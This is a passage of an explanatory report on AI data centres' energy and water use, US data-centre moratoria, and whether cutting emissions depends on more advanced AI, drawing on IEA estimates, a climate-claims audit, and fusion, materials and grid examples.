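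Fear of water shortages has driven some of the local opposition. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that Hill County, near Dallas, approved a one-year pause on data centres in May after several developers approached it. The county acted on concern about its future water supply, before anyone had measured an effect. The previous Berkeley report estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than 0.2% of what public water systems withdraw nationally. But a single large site can have a large effect on a dry county's supply, and power stations use more water to supply the electricity.

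Developers who cannot get a grid connection are turning to gas. Kauf counts 47 GW of planned gas power at American data centres. The IEA finds from satellite images that builders have started work on about a fifth of these projects, and expects 15 to 27 GW to be running worldwide by 2030. Industry analysts expect more. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *US Grid Constraints* that on-site power of all kinds could pass 40 GW by 2028. On-site gas also uses equipment inefficiently, because a data centre without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total, not counting any emissions that AI helps others avoid.

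### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced this federal bill in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill has little chance of passing either chamber, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

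A U.S. Senate bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. The ban would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, household bills and the environment, and expressly ended it. Existing centres could keep running. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, mentions only "new" projects, but the bill itself also covers upgrades.

Under the bill, a site under common ownership or control counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts (MW) and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A site can meet the second test without running any AI.

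The bill has no exemption for hospitals, universities or weather centres. Most would be well below 20 MW, so whether it covered them would depend on what "at scale" means. The table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as before. Its last column shows the result under a New York order with a 50 MW threshold.

| Facility | Estimated power | Federal bill | New York order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital server room with 100 AI chips | 0.15 MW | Probably not covered | Not covered |
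| Weather centre that trains a model on 370 chips | 0.6 MW | Unclear | Not covered |
| University supercomputer with 5,400 AI chips | 8 MW | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Frontier, a US government supercomputer for science | about 25 MW | Covered | Not covered |
| Commercial data centre that rents computing to hospitals | 100 MW | Covered | Covered |

Climate scientists run physics-based simulations on Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer. Under the bill, the government could not upgrade it or build a successor of similar size, even if neither machine ever ran an AI model.

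The bill could also harm weather centres abroad. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other AI "at scale", to any country without comparable laws. ECMWF runs its computers in Italy, so it might be unable to buy new American chips until Italy passed such laws.

Under a moratorium on new data centres, hospitals and small companies that rent computing would depend on existing capacity. Frontier developers could keep training in their existing data centres and outbid smaller customers for the remaining capacity. The moratorium might therefore slow some specialised work more than a ban on frontier training would, while allowing frontier models to keep improving.

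### State and local moratoria

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 MW or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order exempts facilities used primarily for research, education or medical care, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators could use similar exemptions to protect specialised work, though a commercial data centre with some hospital customers would not qualify for New York's.

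Other states have been more cautious. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that Maine's legislature passed a data centre moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to approve no more data centres until they had audited all those in the grid connection process. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) stresses that this was a pause for the audit.

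Local governments have gone much further. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) cites a University of Virginia laboratory that had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November. It counted 73 passed in June but only 28 in September. The most common length is one year. Voters seem to approve of tighter rules. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November went in favour of tighter controls. Days later, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027.

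These measures have delayed little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, which found about 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoria. Only 2.3 GW of that was likely to be late, while the firm expected 38 GW to open nationwide in 2027. Many moratoria did not apply to a project's site or permit, or came at the wrong time to delay it. The audit left out a pause in Texas, where the effect could be larger.

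### What a limit on frontier training would save

AI-focused data centres used 170 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's finding implies that more than half of AI's electricity goes to running models. If so, a government ban on all frontier training that year would have saved at most about 85 TWh, or 0.26% of the world's electricity, if people had kept using existing models. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier suggests a higher share for training, since it found that most of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 went to research and training. But OpenAI is a single frontier laboratory, and many AI data centres mainly serve customers.

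Assuming frontier training takes 20 to 40% of the 170 TWh, a limit would save 34 to 68 TWh a year. But companies would probably not leave the chips idle. In the earlier example, a server that switches from training to serving users draws 3.6 kilowatts instead of 8.4. If every training server switched, the saving would fall to between 19 and 39 TWh a year.

A limit might save more in the long run by preventing new kinds of use. The IEA expects more capable models to enable applications that need much more energy, and a freeze would rule some of them out. But people could still use existing agents and video generators far more than they do now. Data centres' total consumption grew by about 70 TWh in 2025. At that pace, growth would cancel a saving of 19 to 39 TWh within three to seven months.

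## Do energy supply and emission cuts depend on more advanced AI?

Most of the emission cuts needed by 2050 can come from technologies already on sale, and building more of them does not require more advanced AI. Slow permits, crowded grids and expensive loans limit their use more than a lack of new inventions does. Existing AI could cut energy emissions by about 4% if companies used it widely, and most of that AI is specialised. A freeze on frontier models could delay new energy technologies, but these have usually taken decades to reach the market.

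### The bet on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the best-known version of the opposite claim at an AI summit in October 2024. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that, when asked whether AI's energy needs were compatible with climate goals, he said the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he also ruled out meeting the goals "through conservation".

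The heads of AI companies make similar promises. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He has also invested heavily in Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Wired in 2025 that AI could help find new energy sources. Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy and the removal of carbon from the air.

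Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. This stake is a reason to check Schmidt's claim, but it does not make the claim wrong.

Waiting for AI would be costly, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year:

- If emissions fall steadily to zero over 20 years, the total is 400 billion tonnes.
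- If they stay flat for ten years and then fall to zero over the next ten, the total is 600 billion tonnes.

Both paths reach zero in the same year, but the second causes about 0.09°C more warming, by the best estimate of the UN's climate panel. To keep the total at 400 billion tonnes after a ten-year wait, AI would have to end all emissions immediately. The hope of better AI is a poor reason to postpone cuts, though Schmidt did not propose stopping work on clean energy, and countries can build solar farms while they develop AI.

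### What is already on the market

The IEA publishes a scenario in which the energy sector reaches net zero emissions by 2050. This does not necessarily require any new scientific breakthrough, according to the IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*. In the 2023 version of the scenario, technologies still in development provide about 35% of the emission cuts in 2050, down from 46% in the 2021 version. Technologies already on the market provide more than 80% of the cuts needed by 2030, according to IEAGHG's *IEA Net Zero Roadmap Update* (2023).

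*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 version for a figure of "almost half", but that figure comes from the 2021 version. The difference matters because a larger share of unfinished technologies makes a stronger case for AI-led research.

The technologies already on sale have become much cheaper and more common. The table uses figures from the IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* and *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*.

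| Technology | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power generated worldwide | 30 TWh (2010) | about 2,000 TWh (2024) |
| Electric cars' share of new car sales | 0.01% (2010) | about 25% (2025) |
| Battery prices | 100 (2015, as an index) | 25 |
| Share of solar and wind power that costs less than coal or gas | – | about 80% |

The last row compares the cost of generating electricity over a plant's lifetime. It leaves out the cost of connecting the plant to the grid and of supplying backup power when there is no sun or wind. Cheaper batteries reduce the cost of backup power, especially overnight, but not for weeks of dark, still winter weather.

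RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* finds that solar and battery installation in 2025 had roughly reached the rate that the IEA's original scenario set for 2030. The scenario also needed the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency to double, but it fell. Most ways to save energy, such as insulation and heat pumps, are old technologies.

The 35% still in development is mostly in areas where clean options are scarce, such as steel, cement, aviation and shipping. Engineers have already made steel with hydrogen instead of coal, and are working on capturing carbon dioxide at cement plants. According to the IEA, the challenge in many cases is to bring such technologies to commercial scale in time. That requires large factories and customers willing to pay more at first. AI could improve the designs, but someone would still have to finance the first plants.

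### Grids, permits and money

Schmidt is right that the world is far from its climate goals. Under the policies in force in October 2024, it was heading for 2.4°C of warming by 2100, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). A finished solar farm earns nothing until the grid can take its power, and the same study finds that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. It also finds that waiting times for transformers and cables doubled in three years.

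Much of the time it takes to build a new power line goes on choosing a route, negotiating with landowners, getting permits and fighting lawsuits. Better software can shorten the studies involved, but a court or a town council still has to decide. IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* reports that renewable capacity grows nearly fourfold by 2035 in the latest net zero scenario, and construction on that scale adds to the pressure.

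Finance is the main obstacle in many poorer countries. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Solar and wind farms have no fuel to buy, so nearly all of their cost comes at the start and the interest rate makes a large difference.

Take a solar farm that costs $800 per kilowatt, produces 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt and lasts 25 years. The yearly payment on the loan is:

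payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−25)

Here r is the interest rate. Ignoring running costs, this gives:

| Case | Yearly payment per kilowatt | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% interest | $57 | 3.2 cents |
| 12% interest | $102 | 5.7 cents |
| 12% interest, with panels at half price | $89 | 5.0 cents |

The last row assumes that panels make up a quarter of the total cost. Even if AI halved the price of panels, electricity from the farm with the expensive loan would still cost more than electricity from the farm with the cheap loan and ordinary panels. A loan guarantee from a development bank could therefore help more than a new solar material.

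Stern and colleagues think that AI could help with finance too. Lenders charge more in poorer countries partly because they know little about how earlier projects turned out, and AI could gather such data and estimate the risks more accurately. A language model would be useful for reading thousands of project reports, though they would first have to be made public.

### Two estimates of what AI could save

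The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. It collected real cases in which AI had saved energy, then calculated the effect of using the same applications throughout industry, transport and buildings. For example, AI that controls heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's. The estimate assumes that companies overcome many of the barriers to using AI, but allows for some places that lack the digital equipment. It excludes breakthroughs, such as a new battery material.

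The study's summary gives the saving as about 5% of energy emissions, while the detailed chapter gives it as about 4%. The lower figure fits better, since the saving of 1.4 billion tonnes is 4% of the 35 billion tonnes that came from burning fuel in 2024. The saving is also about four times the 350 million tonnes that the IEA now expects data centres to cause in 2035.

This is an estimate of what is possible, not an IEA forecast. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure such wide use, and that the real effect could be marginal. The agency's 2026 update found that energy companies' biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills. According to the IEA, policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity use. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts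 this slow adoption with the rapid growth of data centres.

Savings can also lead people to use more energy, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI made cars use 10% less energy per kilometre but people drove 12% further, total energy use would be 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 times the original, so the whole saving would disappear. The IEA mentions self-driving cars that draw passengers away from public transport and AI that makes oil and gas cheaper to produce. It does not subtract these effects from the 1.4 billion tonnes.

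Stern and colleagues arrive at a much larger saving of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Their figure counts all greenhouse gases and covers only three sectors:

| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get more electricity from the same solar and wind farms | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make alternative proteins tastier and cheaper | 0.9–1.6, or 1.7–3.0 in a more ambitious case |
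| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase car sharing, find cheaper battery materials and place chargers better | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

They assume that new products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. To place a product on the curve, they rate how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, each on a five-colour scale. They then judge how AI would change each rating by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. The result depends heavily on these judgements about AI's effects, and the underlying data is not public.

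The food estimate is the most speculative. In the ambitious case, AI raises alternative proteins from 8–14% of the market to 27–50% by 2035, because models that predict protein structures help companies find better ingredients. This accounts for 3.0 of the 5.4 billion tonnes of emission cuts at the top of the range. Protein models can affect the price and taste of food, but not the habits and culture that also shape what people eat.

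The power estimate also seems high, because it assumes that AI could raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20% per unit of capacity. AI can forecast output and help the grid take more of it, but it cannot increase the wind or sunlight that a farm receives. If a wind farm loses 5% of its possible output because the grid is full, perfect management would raise its output by only about 5%. The 20% gain that Google's DeepMind reported from forecasting the output of its wind farms was in the economic value of the electricity, since buyers pay more for power that a seller can promise in advance.

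Neither estimate depends on more advanced AI. Stern and colleagues consider AI "in its current format", and the IEA includes only known applications. Most of those are specialised programs that predict demand, control machines or find gas leaks in satellite images. Both estimates could be too low if future AI is far more useful, but neither provides evidence that it will be.

### An audit of 154 climate claims

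In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst who has worked with renewable energy companies, checked what kind of AI such claims refer to and how well supported they are. Six campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth, commissioned the work, according to Friends of the Earth's *Report Exposes Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* (2026).

Joshi collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions or helps a technology that does. The eight sources were two chapters of the IEA's study, the paper by Stern and colleagues, a comment in Nature by a Microsoft executive, three other Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report. In September and October 2025, Joshi sorted each claim by the type of AI involved and by the strongest evidence the source cited for it.

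| | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| **Type of AI** | |
| "Traditional" AI | 97% (150 claims) |
| Consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT | 3% (4 claims) |
| **Strongest evidence cited** | |
| Published academic work | 26% |
| Company websites and reports | 29% |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

All four claims about consumer generative AI came from a 2023 Microsoft publication. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, makes developers more productive. Joshi found no example of a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

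Google had often repeated that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this claim to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based it on experience with clients. Google also wrote that its solar mapping tool would help partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes, but it explains in its footnotes that the figure covers everything the solar panels would save, including panels that people would have installed without the tool. The IEA cited many academic papers, but it relied on a building-cost company's website for a claim that AI can avoid up to half of material waste.

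The audit is weaker evidence on whether the claims are true. The campaign groups went too far when they announced that 74% of the claims were "unproven". That figure is the share that cited no published academic work, and a company may describe a real saving without citing a paper. Joshi also looked only at the written examples, not at the calculations behind the large global estimates.

The "traditional" category also includes 17 claims in which the exact type of AI was unclear, and generative AI with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. Such a chatbot may well be built on a general-purpose model, so the 97% does not show how many of the applications could work without one.

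The IEA made some of the same points in 2025, when it called its estimate exploratory and wrote that AI was not a "silver bullet". The companies have said publicly that AI will bring a net benefit. Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, argued this in the Nature comment, citing the IEA as well as Stern and colleagues.

David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the organisation Climate Change AI, agrees with Joshi's main distinction. In a post that Joshi quotes, he wrote that climate work mostly relies on kinds of AI other than energy-hungry language models such as ChatGPT, and that people can have one without the other. Rolnick has long promoted machine learning for climate work, so he has no reason to play down its benefits. His point applies to the tools in use now, while Schmidt and Altman mostly mean AI that does not exist yet.

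### Fusion

Fusion joins light atoms to release energy, as the sun does. In a tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, magnets hold a ring of gas, called a plasma, at more than 100 million degrees. The plasma is so unstable that the machine has to adjust its magnets thousands of times a second.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion machine. The network took measurements of the magnetic field and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, because mistakes in the real machine could damage it. It then held real plasma in several shapes, and once kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Princeton used a similar method on a tokamak in San Diego. Their network predicted a common instability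 about 300 milliseconds in advance and changed the plasma to avoid it.

Both were specialised networks that contained no language model and could only control a plasma. Google DeepMind is now working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is possible mainly because of new superconducting magnets, which Commonwealth and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested in 2021.

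No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet. Engineers need to control the plasma, build walls that survive years of bombardment by neutrons, produce enough fuel, and make the plant cheap enough to compete with solar power. General-purpose AI could help with the designs, but each design has to be built and tested. If generation accounts for half of a household's electricity bill and the grid for most of the rest, even free fusion power would cut the bill by only half.

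### New materials

Materials research is a better case for AI because there are far more possible materials than anyone could test. According to the IEA, scientists have made fewer than 0.01% of possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could lead to cheaper solar panels.

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its specialised model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 of them seemed stable enough to make, and other laboratories had already made 736 independently. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Stability alone doesn't make a crystal suitable for a better battery, which must also charge quickly, last for years and be cheap to manufacture.

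Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, got further in 2024. They used specialised models to narrow 32 million candidate materials to 18, made one of them, and used it in a small battery that lit a bulb. The material could cut the lithium in a battery by up to 70%, but the battery was a prototype, and better conductors already existed.

General-purpose AI has also begun to contribute. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that its Discovery system, which combines language-model agents with simulation tools, had helped its scientists find a new coolant for data centres in about 200 hours. The scientists then made a sample. As with the protein-design experiments, the language model organised the search and specialised programs did much of the calculation.

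Energy technologies take decades to reach the market after they are discovered, which limits how much AI can speed them up. The IEA finds that technologies such as lithium-ion batteries and solar panels took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. At that pace, a material discovered in 2027 would go on sale in 2057 and reach the mass market in 2077. If AI halved both periods, the dates would be 2042 and 2052, still too late to contribute much to net zero by 2050.

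AI could do more by 2050 for technologies that already have prototypes. A large battery factory can produce 10 billion data points a day, and specialised models can search them for the causes of faults. Carbon capture is another common target for AI research, but it may not matter much. Hauber (2026) notes in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization and storage* that carbon capture supplies less than 5% of the emission cuts by 2050 in the IEA's projections.

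### Running and extending the grid

AI could have the quickest effect on the grid, by getting more out of existing equipment. The IEA estimates that sensors and AI could free up to 175 GW of capacity on existing transmission lines, more than the growth it expects in data centres' power demand by 2030.

A transmission line heats up as it carries current and sags towards the ground if it gets too hot. Operators have usually set a fixed limit on the current that is safe on a hot, still day. On a cool or windy day, the line loses heat faster and can carry more. Heating grows with the square of the current, so a line that loses 44% more heat to the wind can carry 20% more current (1.2² = 1.44). Specialised programs estimate the limit hour by hour from sensor readings and weather forecasts. AI can also locate faults, which the IEA says could shorten power cuts by 30 to 50%.

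| Field | Kind of AI | What people have built with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion control | Specialised | Controllers for experimental machines |
| GNoME | Specialised | A list of predicted crystals |
| Microsoft's battery material | Specialised | A small test battery |
| Microsoft's coolant | General-purpose and specialised | A laboratory sample |
| Transmission limits | Specialised | Systems already running on some grids |

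General-purpose models may be most useful for paperwork. A new power line or nuclear plant can require thousands of pages of applications and environmental reviews. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has been developing PermitAI, which uses language models to search past environmental reviews. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory began working with Microsoft on AI that drafts safety documents for nuclear licences. Language models could also ease energy companies' shortage of digital skills, since an engineer who cannot program can ask a model to write the code.

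A freeze would leave these tools in place, and current models are already good at searching and drafting documents. Later models would make fewer mistakes, which could save officials some checking. But a project whose application is processed faster still has to wait in the same queue for a transformer, and neighbours who oppose a power line can still challenge it in court.
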